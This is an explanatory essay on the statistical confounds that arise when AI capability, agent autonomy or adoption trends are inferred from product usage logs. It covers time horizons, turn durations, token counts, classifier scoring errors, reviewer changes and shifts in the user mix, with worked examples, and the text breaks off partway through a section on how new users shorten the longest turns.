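# Confounds when inferring AI capability or autonomy trends from product usage data

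## From product logs to claims about models

Companies that sell AI products collect usage data, or telemetry, which covers times, actions, settings and content that software has sorted into categories. AI companies now publish figures from this data. Anthropic, for instance, reports how long its coding agent works before it stops. A rise in such a figure can mean that models have become more capable or more autonomous, as readers often assume. But the figure also changes when different people sign up, when existing users bring different work, when schools close for the summer, when a price changes, or when a designer changes a default setting. Separating these influences is a problem of causal inference.

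Each entry in a raw log marks an event, such as a user sending a message, an agent running a command or somebody pressing stop. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a proposal for measuring how far businesses have adopted AI, lists what deployed systems already record: invocations (calls to the system), sessions, turns and task outcomes. A turn is one stretch of agent work, from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Raw logs don't record how hard a task was, and often don't reliably record whether the work was good, so analysts have to add these measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use coding agents, used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and an estimate of the time a human would need as a proxy for difficulty.

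Forecasters want product logs partly because they contain so much data. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) may have a couple of hundred items, while *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. It found that the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about one request in three.

Logs also record work that somebody wanted done, and benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to how well models do such work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its office, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capability index.

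### Three things a rising line can show

*Capability* is what a model can do on a given task under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asks it to. *Exercised autonomy* is how far an agent in actual use works without human direction or approval. *Adoption* is how many people use the product and how much of their work they use it for. An upward trend in a company's usage data may reflect any of the three.

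An agent's autonomy can change without any change in the model's capability, which talk of "increasingly autonomous models" can obscure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and walks one imaginary agent through them with the same model, tools and request. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can run unattended if the job is simple and well specified. The paper's definition concerns what the developer designed, whereas logs show what people did with the design, hence the term "exercised autonomy". If a company removes a confirmation prompt, exercised autonomy can rise overnight even though the model hasn't changed.

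Adoption figures can mislead because they count users without measuring how much each one uses the product. Young points out that an employee who tries an assistant twice a week and one whose whole job has changed around it look the same on a usage dashboard. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts anyone who has taken one intentional action in the past 28 days as active. In workplace monitoring data that Young cites, 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools.

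Agent runtime depends on the share of researchers who use agents, the number of agents each one runs at once, and how long each agent keeps going. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI researchers collectively ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. For October, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at the same time, which reflects their working habits at least as much as the model. A better model could even reduce runtime by finishing sooner.

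### Time horizons

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes an average of their successful completion times. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

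P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage. People often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour turn in a product log is almost unrelated to a two-hour time horizon.

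Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's time-horizon estimates on November 20, 2026. The old tasks had become too easy to give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and the new set includes far longer ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that gains are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. It says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

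The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's estimated horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

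Horizons estimated from company data are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal reports that the investor and author Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks, and got about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, while an employee's requests usually aren't, so the gap doesn't mean that METR misjudged the models by that factor. A horizon from company logs depends on the model, the people who gave it work, the work they chose, and how the results were judged.

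### What goes into a usage figure

That mixture can be written down. Let Y be any figure from a product log, such as average turn duration or the share of tasks that succeed. Then

Y = f(M, U, T, D, P, C, R)

M is the model, U the users, T the tasks they bring, D the design of the product, P its price and usage limits, and C the calendar. R is the measuring method, which includes what counts as a turn, which sessions the analyst drops, and which classifier grades the outcome. All seven can change between March and October, so a difference between those months may not come from the model.

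Available computing power is another confound. OpenAI found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and that the rise coincided with heavier use of its coding agent. It also noted that the computing power available to them had grown significantly over the same period, which lets people run more experiments whatever agent they use.

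What an analyst should do about the other six inputs depends on the question, and there are three that people tend to run together.

*What happened to usage?* The answer is October's figure minus March's, which requires accurate counting but no theory of causes. It may be all that matters to someone who is planning data centers or worried about how much unsupervised agent activity there is.

The like-for-like effect of a new model is the effect of replacing the old model with the new one while keeping users, tasks, product and everything else the same. This comes closest to measuring capability. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4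 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because METR chose the task, the experiment cannot show what people would have chosen to do with the better model.

*What is the total effect of a new model?* The analyst again swaps the models, but now lets people respond, for example by trying harder tasks, approving actions with less scrutiny, or using the product more. Prices and dates still have to match on both sides, except for differences the new model caused. People forecasting AI's effects on research or employment mostly want this estimate.

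### A better model and a flat success rate

Suppose users bring 200 tasks a month to an agent. The easy tasks would each take a person one hour, and the hard ones would take four. The old model succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. The new model succeeds on 90% and 50%. Encouraged by the improvement, users start to bring more hard tasks.

| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Overall success | Human hours of work completed |
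|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old mix of tasks | 120 of 150 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 200 |
| New model, old mix of tasks | 135 of 150 | 25 of 50 | 80% | 235 |
| New model, new mix of tasks | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% | 290 |

The company's logs contain the first and last rows. The success rate is 70% both before and after, so someone who looks only at that rate may decide that the new model is no better. The standard remedy is to adjust for difficulty by comparing success rates separately for easy and hard tasks. This shows a gain of ten percentage points in each group, which is the correct like-for-like answer.

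Holding the mix of tasks at its old level gives a wrong estimate of the new model's total effect. The total effect on the success rate is zero, because the improvement and the harder work cancel out. The total effect on the amount of work completed is 90 hours, but an analyst who holds the mix fixed gets only 35. This leaves out the 55 hours of work completed because the new model led people to attempt more.

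In a second version of the story, the first and last rows stay the same, but the tasks became harder because the sales team signed up an engineering firm that month. The firm would have come even without the new model. The old model would have completed 240 hours of work on the harder mix, so 40 hours of the rise come from the new customer and 50 from the new model. (On the old mix, the new model's gain would be 35 hours, because each extra success adds fewer hours when tasks are shorter.) In this version, the analyst has to adjust for the mix of tasks to get the model's total effect right. The log is identical in both versions, so telling them apart requires information about why people changed what they asked for.

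### Confounders, mediators and selection bias

In the version with the engineering firm, the change in tasks is a *confounder*, something that affects the usage figure and changes along with the model, so an analyst can mistake its effect for the model's. In the version where the new model made people bolder, the change in tasks is a *mediator*, a step through which a better model changes the figure.

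A café example shows the difference between a confounder and a mediator. The owner hires a better barista in the first week of a cold spell, and sales go up. Cold weather increases coffee sales whoever is behind the counter, so it is a confounder and the owner should adjust for it. Regulars also start to bring their friends because the coffee has improved, which makes the number of customers a mediator. If the owner controls for that number, the estimate will leave out most of the barista's effect on sales.

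*Selection bias* arises when the cases an analyst sees differ systematically from the ones that matter. Suppose the café's owner judges the barista by asking only customers who still come in a month later. The owner will miss anyone who disliked the coffee and went elsewhere. Product logs lose dissatisfied users in the same way, and analysts may drop more cases themselves. OpenAI calculated success rates only for tasks whose outcome its classifier could establish. If difficult research tends to end ambiguously, those rates underrepresent it. Selection bias can also affect benchmarks. In a later post for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors acknowledged possible selection bias in a suite built mostly from tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

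Adjusting for difficulty can introduce selection bias. Perhaps only experienced users, who knew how to word a request and when to step in, tried hard tasks with the old model, while users of all experience levels try them with the new one. Comparing performance on hard tasks would then compare experts using the old model with a mixed group using the new one, making the improvement look smaller than it is.

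Usage data can also overstate gains in capability. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46%. This comparison stays within a single band of difficulty, but The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise, since an agent may be much better suited to one task than to another that would take a person just as long.

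## How autonomy is measured from logs, and how the measures shift

Researchers measure exercised autonomy from product logs in two ways. They can use times or counts, such as the minutes an agent works before it stops or the amount of text it produces, or they can have a classifier, usually another AI model, score the record of a session. Times and counts are precise but only loosely related to autonomy. A classifier can score autonomy itself, but it makes mistakes, and its scores can jump when somebody changes the classifier.

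### Timing a turn

The best-known time-based measure of autonomy comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The study timed every turn in interactive sessions, from when Claude started working until it stopped.

Most turns are short. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic offered two hypotheses for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to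 more tightly defined work.

The finding that Claude Code was working for longer therefore describes roughly the longest 1% of turns. Many other users may also have changed how they use the agent without moving the median, because each turn counts once, however long it is. Suppose the log holds 1,000 one-minute turns, and users then combine 400 of those requests into ten that take 40 minutes each. The median is still one minute, but 40% of the agent's working time is now in long unattended turns. A company could avoid this problem by also publishing the share of agent time spent in long turns.

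Turn duration also depends on how often the agent stops to ask the user something. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or access. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. If a new version asked more questions, its turns would get shorter even if it had become better at working alone.

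### Speed, subagents and slow tools

The same model can take very different times over the same request. A simple formula covers most of the reasons:

duration = N/s + W

A turn lasts N/s + W, where N is the number of tokens (word fragments) the agent must generate one after another, s is the number it generates per second, and W is the time it waits for tools such as test programs. If an agent generates 60,000 tokens at 50 per second and waits ten minutes for tests, the turn lasts 20 + 10 = 30 minutes.

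Turns get shorter when the provider speeds up the output. Anthropic mentions a Fast Mode for its Opus 4.6 model that generates text 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. With that setting, the example turn falls to 18 minutes, although the agent does the same work with the same freedom. Subagents, which are helper agents that work on parts of a job at the same time, also shorten turns. If three of them share the writing equally, the turn takes less than 17 minutes. A product's turn durations could therefore fall even while it does more unsupervised work.

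Slow tools have the opposite effect. If the tests have to queue and the wait grows to an hour, the example turn lasts 80 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined a small sample of very long runs, using Claude Code telemetry that a software-analytics company gathered from other businesses. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Both runs would look highly autonomous on a chart of turn durations.

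The software around the model (the harness) can also change how long a run takes. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter from February 2026, relays a side-by-side test in which Opus 4.6 finished in 9 seconds in one harness and 16 seconds in Claude Code.

The definition of a turn also varies between analysts. Jellyfish Research reports a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. Its data comes from different customers and somewhat later months, so the agents may have run for longer. But Jellyfish also builds its turns from whole minutes between one user action and the next, includes gaps in which the agent was idle, and adds one minute to the difference between the start and the end. The shortest turn it can record is therefore one minute, which is also its median. Because of these differences, the two figures are very weak evidence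 about whose customers give agents more freedom.

### Turn duration and the time horizon

When Anthropic published its study, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Although the second figure is about a seventh of the first, it doesn't follow that even the boldest users gave the model only a seventh of the work it could handle.

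The division fails because a time horizon is measured in human working time, while a turn is measured in the agent's running time. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains about five hours of human work, and the apparent gap disappears. If it works three times as fast, the turn contains about two hours, and some of the gap remains. Neither published figure includes the agent's speed relative to a person, which also varies from task to task.

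Unlike turn duration, a time horizon is also tied to a success rate, so a model can't lengthen its horizon by being slow or getting stuck. An agent that spends 50 minutes repeating the same mistake raises the turn-duration percentile as much as one that spends 50 minutes building a working program. METR's agents also work without interruption, whereas Claude Code's users often stop the agent to correct it.

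Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable and says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them. Yet it concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true, but the two figures can't establish it without a conversion from agent time to human time. In Anthropic's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So employees were using more of the model's ability, but the data doesn't show how much was left unused.

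Analysts can try to estimate how long a person would have needed for the work in each transcript. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge for this and checked it against 34 human estimates. The judge was within a factor of two to three on average, with occasional larger errors. With a threefold error, a turn estimated at three hours could represent one hour of human work or nine. The estimates are probably good enough for comparing large groups of turns, but they are too rough to show whether the longest turns fall short of a five-hour horizon.

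Jellyfish Research mixes up task length and running time. It cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months, and infers that by the end of 2026 agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task. But METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, so a model could follow METR's trend exactly while its own running times fell.

### Counting tokens and actions

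Token counts avoid some of the problems with measuring elapsed time. In the example above, the agent generates 60,000 tokens whether it writes quickly or slowly, and waiting in the queue for the test server adds none. Companies already record tokens because they bill for them.

Some models use far more tokens than others for the same work. Latent Space reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran several Claude models through the same set of benchmarks, Sonnet 4.5 generated about 25 million output tokens and Sonnet 4.6 about 74 million. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher, at 51 against 43, but Opus 4.6 scored 53 with about 58 million tokens. If a company moved all its users from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its token count could triple even if their requests stayed the same.

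The count also depends on what people ask for. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's report on how people use Claude, counts the tokens in work-related conversations, including the model's internal reasoning. Conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Anthropic did not adjust the counts for which model served each conversation, so they reflect both the request and the model.

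More tokens can accompany more human involvement. Anthropic matched each conversation to the occupation that normally does such work. Conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Claude wrote more per turn in them, but the users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Using token count as a measure of autonomy would make these users look more hands-off, even though they sent more messages.

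Counting actions per instruction comes closer to measuring autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. A classifier also listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. When users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do, it took about 16. The count therefore rises as control shifts to Claude, as expected. But it also depends on how the agent divides up its work, since an agent can edit five files with one command or with five.

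### Scores for autonomy and success

Anthropic (2026) introduced scores for autonomy and success in the January edition of its Economic Index. It produces them by asking Claude fixed questions about transcripts. Since then, it has used at least two autonomy scales, which measure different things.

The February study scored individual tool calls, which are single actions such as sending an email, from 1 to 10. The calls came from Anthropic's programming interface (API), which other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. A low score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgment. It therefore treats the scores as useful for comparing actions and draws few conclusions from any single score.

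A high score on this scale doesn't require a capable model. The groups of actions with the highest average autonomy included routine computer system health checks (8.0) and automatic meeting reminders (7.6). A business that launched ten thousand reminder bots would raise the average even if they ran on an old, cheap model.

The June edition of the Economic Index rates whole conversations from 1 to 5 on how much Claude decides on its own. Requests for websites, games and presentations leave many choices open, so they score higher than translations and calculations, where the source text or the sum largely fixes the answer. The average will therefore rise if people ask for more websites and fewer translations. Anthropic also found that types of output with higher autonomy scores tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68 in its chat and Cowork products. If average autonomy and token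 use rise together, both may be responding to the same change in what people ask for.

No formula converts one scale into the other. For example, a reminder bot scores high on the first because nobody is directing it, but would presumably score low on the second because it has little to decide.

Success rates depend just as heavily on how success is defined. In the study of 400,000 sessions, one classifier read the full transcript and judged whether the user had achieved their goal, while others looked for evidence in the transcript. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if the judgment was favorable and there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or explicit confirmation from the user. Among users whom Claude rated as having at least intermediate expertise, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful and 28–33% were verified successes,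 and either measure could be charted as the "success rate".

The verified success rate also depends on how often sessions contain evidence of success. In sessions that produced code, users in management occupations had the highest rate, slightly above software engineers. They may be good at directing an agent, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to say when they got what they asked for. A product update that made the agent run tests more often could also raise the rate, even if the code didn't improve.

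### Errors in the classifier

These scores are difficult to check. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, and Claude Code sessions can be too long and complicated for human graders to determine what happened. Anthropic can compare some labels with records that the software keeps automatically. It found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labeled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the classifier recognizes coding, but its other judgments, such as whether the user was satisfied or who was in charge, are much harder to confirm from such records.

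When Anthropic checked a measure of oversight by hand, it found that Claude mostly erred by seeing human involvement where there was none. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a tool call as having no human involved. The opposite mistake is easier to make because transcripts can contain a lot of human writing without any human oversight, as when an agent moderates user messages. Anthropic reports that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and advises readers to treat its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

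A little algebra shows what such an error does to a trend. Let π be the true share of calls with a human involved, and let f be the share of the remaining calls in which the classifier wrongly sees one. If it makes no mistakes in the other direction, the published share is

π + (1 − π)f

Suppose f is 30%. A published figure of 73% then means a true figure of about 61%. If the company later improves its classifier and f falls to 10%, the published figure drops to 65% even if the true figure stays the same. Readers could mistake this for a decline in supervision. Leaving the classifier unchanged is safer, but the published figures would still understate any change. With f fixed at 30%, a true fall of ten percentage points would appear as a fall of seven.

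The wording of a question can also create errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude answers researchers' questions about large samples of conversations. If a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation contains almost no relevant evidence. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations prefers sedentary activities. Likewise, if researchers ask what went wrong in each session, Claude will report a problem even for sessions where nothing went wrong.

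The remedy is to allow an answer such as "not applicable", as the February study did, but errors still occur. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic withdrew all the answers to one of the University of Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

### Which work enters the sample

The February study sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from the API. The sample is representative of tool calls but not of the jobs that agents do, because jobs with more calls are more likely to be sampled.

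Suppose agents carry out 100 jobs. Ninety are short, with five tool calls each and an autonomy score of 3. Ten are long, with 200 calls each and a score of 6. The average score across jobs is 3.3, but the average across calls is 5.4 because the long jobs supply 2,000 of the 2,450 calls. Then a new model splits its work into smaller steps, and each long job takes 400 calls. The average across calls rises to 5.7, though every job has the same score and the users have changed nothing.

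The standard correction for over-counting long jobs weights each call by one divided by the number of calls in its job. Anthropic can't do this for its API because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. It acknowledges that its sample over-represents long workflows such as software engineering. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of tool calls, but its share of jobs or customers could be much lower.

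Privacy rules remove rare cases from the data. Anthropic Insights groups similar conversations into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic says that tasks only a few customers perform will not appear in its analysis. This may have little effect on simple measures, such as an average score across the whole sample. It matters more to anyone looking for unusual behavior, since the most autonomous uses of a new model may well begin with a handful of customers.

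A threshold can also make gradual growth look sudden. In a hypothetical study with a minimum of 50 accounts, a new use with 40 accounts one month and 60 the next would appear only in the second month. If the company then raised the minimum to 100, the use would disappear from the results while it was still growing. This problem will probably get worse, because Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies to protect users' privacy.

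### A change of reviewers

Changing the scorers can hide a real improvement. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026 and scored them on a nine-part checklist that included response delays, interruptions and audio quality. The recordings came in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. The main outcome was the average of the nine scores, in standard deviations.

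The agent appeared to make no progress on the raw averages, which had a trend of 0.002 standard deviations per month, but the team of reviewers changed over the same period. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until May 21. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored part of a single batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

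Zhang and Esposito write the average score of a batch as

ȳₜ = θₜ + Σᵣ sᵣₜγᵣ + ε̄ₜ

Here ȳₜ is the average score in batch t, and θₜ is how reliable the agent was at that time. Each reviewer r has a constant tendency γᵣ to score high or low, and scores a share sᵣₜ of the batch. The last term, ε̄ₜ, is random noise, which shrinks as the batch gets bigger. The difference between two batches t and t′ is therefore

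ȳₜ′ − ȳₜ = (θₜ′ − θₜ) + Σᵣ(sᵣₜ′ − sᵣₜ)γᵣ + (ε̄ₜ′ − ε̄ₜ)

The middle term reflects B's growing share, not a change in the agent. Between the batches of May 9 and August 10, B's share rose from zero to 43%, which lowered the average by 0.34 (0.43 × 0.79). This offset most of the 0.48 rise in the adjusted score, so the raw average rose by only 0.13.

The correction is possible because A and B scored recordings from the same batches, and within a batch the agent is equally reliable for both reviewers. A's average is θₜ plus A's tendency, and B's average is θₜ plus B's tendency. Subtracting one from the other removes θₜ and leaves the difference between the reviewers, apart from noise. Nine batches of overlap are enough to estimate that difference quite precisely.

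If B had simply replaced A on May 21, this calculation would have been impossible. Suppose the average score had then fallen by 0.3. The agent might have become 0.3 worse if B was as strict as A, or 0.5 better if B was 0.8 stricter. Both cases would produce the same scores, so collecting more wouldn't show which had happened.

After adjusting for reviewers and smoothing out some of the noise, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and August 10. The improvement doesn't depend on the exact adjustment, because reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 standard deviations per month, slightly more than the adjusted trend of 0.102.

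The method assumes that the two reviewers got equally difficult interviews within each batch. If B's were harder, part of the 0.79 gap would reflect the interviews and not B's strictness. The method also assumes that the gap stays roughly constant. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches, more variation than chance would easily explain, but B was stricter every time and the gap showed no trend. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the data would not show it.

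The adjustment also does not correct for changes in who is being interviewed. The share of interviews for software jobs, for example, rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. Support tickets offer some independent evidence that the agent really improved, since tickets about interviews fell by about 10% per month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the direction of the change but gives little indication of its size.

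A single correction for B's strictness would not have worked for every measure. B scored response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and B flagged fewer critical failures. Estimating the trend in any one of these measures requires estimating the difference between the reviewers on that measure.

A checklist can also miss a change altogether. The reviewer's overall impression of an unreleased test version of the agent fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 within weeks, but the nine checklist scores barely changed because none of them covered what had gone wrong. An AI classifier given a fixed set of questions can likewise miss new behavior by agents.

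### Rescoring old transcripts

The same reasoning applies when an AI model does the grading. Zhang and Esposito write that "a judge version is a rater", so a company that upgrades its classifier has in effect replaced one rater with another.

With an AI classifier, the company can create the overlap afterwards by running the new version on old transcripts. Suppose it published a success rate of 60% in March. It then changed its classifier and published 66% in October. If it keeps a sample of transcripts from both months, it can fill in the other two cells of this table:

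| | March transcripts | October transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 60% | 57% |
| New classifier | 68% | 66% |

The success rate fell by two points according to the new classifier and by three according to the old one, although the published figures suggest a gain of six points. The change should be read along a row, which keeps the judge constant, and not along the diagonal. This design is cleaner than the one with human reviewers because both judges grade the same transcripts, so neither gets a harder set.

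It also helps to have the old classifier's score for October. In the table, the new version scores eight points higher than the old one in March and nine points higher in October, so one correction would work for both months. If the gap had instead grown from eight points to 20, the two versions would be scoring some kind of session differently, perhaps long sessions with many subagents, and that kind would have become more common. No single correction would then be valid, and people would have to grade some of those sessions themselves.

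Rescoring old conversations can't correct for a change in how they were sampled. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used a seven-day sample. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) used conversations from February 5 to 12, which coincided with the release of Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic switched to sampling some conversations every day and reporting monthly figures. It also introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produces. These labels can't be compared with earlier values unless someone applies the classifier to old conversations. For measures that continue from earlier editions, a trend from February to June would compare one launch week with a monthly average. An analyst with access to the new data could split it into seven-day samples and measure how much they vary. If the difference between February and June is no larger than that variation,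 it may not reflect a real trend.

Companies may have to delete old conversations, which would make it impossible to rescore them with a new classifier. A fixed public dataset can partly replace them. In its pilot, Anthropic ran researchers' questions on WildChat, a public dataset of AI chat conversations, before applying them to its own users' data. A company could score the same WildChat sample with each new classifier and publish how the results changed, although a correction based on chats may not suit long coding sessions.

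It would be wise to repeat this on a schedule, not only when somebody announces a change. The interviewing agent's scores moved substantially between logged releases, and Zhang and Esposito say one possible cause is that the supplier silently updated the model without changing its name. A classifier that runs on a supplier's model could change in the same way. A stable classifier can also be wrong. If it gives too much credit for confident summaries, and newer models write more of them, measured success will rise in every rescored series. Catching that error requires checking what happened to the work, for example whether anyone kept the code.

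## Changes in who uses the product

People who sign up for an AI product this month often differ from those who signed up a year ago. As new users join, the average across all users can move even if nobody changes how they use the product. This composition effect can be large in AI products because they gain users quickly.

The share of users who pay for a product can fall even as the number who pay rises. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites reports that ChatGPT's paying customers rose from 6 million in January 2024 to 20 million in April 2025. Total users grew faster over the same period, from 110 million to 500 million, so the paying share fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Somebody who saw only the percentages might think people were losing interest in paying for AI.

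The mix of users has kept changing since then. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's daily users in India grew sevenfold in a year, and OpenAI's update for the first quarter of 2026 describes a broader range of people in more countries.

### Splitting a change in an average

Demographers and economists have a standard way to measure a composition effect. Divide the users into groups, and let wᵢ be group i's share of all users and yᵢ its average on the figure of interest. The overall average is Y = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, and its change between two dates is

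ΔY = Σᵢ w̄ᵢΔyᵢ + Σᵢ ȳᵢΔwᵢ

Δ marks a change between the two dates, and a bar marks the average of the two dates' values. The sum containing Δyᵢ is the *within-group* part, which comes from changes in the groups' own averages. The sum containing Δwᵢ is the *between-group* part, which comes from some groups growing faster than others. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955.

A company might track how many users of its coding agent turn on auto-approve, the setting that lets the agent act without the user confirming each action.

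| | Experienced users' share | Their auto-approval rate | New users' share | Their auto-approval rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| After | 25% | 44% | 75% | 24% | 29% |

The auto-approval rate rose by four points in each group, yet the overall rate fell by one point. The increases within groups added four points to the overall rate, but the shift in share between groups subtracted five. Experienced users, whose rate averaged 42% over the two dates, lost 25 points of share to new users, whose rate averaged 22%, and −0.25 × 42 + 0.25 × 22 = −5. If each group had kept a 50% share, the overall rate would have risen to 34%.

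When the groups change by different amounts, the split depends on which period's mix of users is applied. Suppose experienced users had gone from 40% to 48% and new users had stayed at 20%. The within-group part of the change would be four percentage points with the old mix (half of eight) and two with the new mix (a quarter of eight). Kitagawa's formula averages the two shares and gives three. An analyst who publishes a decomposition should say which shares it uses, because the choice can double the answer.

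Groups become unwieldy when users differ in many ways at once, such as country, occupation, plan and experience. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version that uses regression. The analyst fits an equation at each date that predicts the figure from users' characteristics, and then splits the change in the average:

Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = (X̄₁ − X̄₀)β₀ + X̄₁(β₁ − β₀)

X̄ stands for the users' average characteristics (plus a constant), and β for the coefficients that link those characteristics to the figure. (X̄₁ − X̄₀)β₀ is the change the new mix of users would have caused by itself. X̄₁(β₁ − β₀) is the change among users with the same characteristics. In the auto-approval example, these terms are again −5 and +4.

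Both formulas divide up a change without identifying its causes. The four points within groups could come from a better model, a redesigned menu or a holiday. The five points between groups could even be part of the model's total effect, if its quality attracted the new users. The groups may also be too broad. If "new" means anyone with fewer than 50 sessions, an influx of first-day users changes the mix inside that group, and the formula will count this as a change in behavior.

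### How newcomers shorten the longest turns

New users can also move extreme percentiles, such as the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code, which passed 45 minutes and then fell in early 2026.

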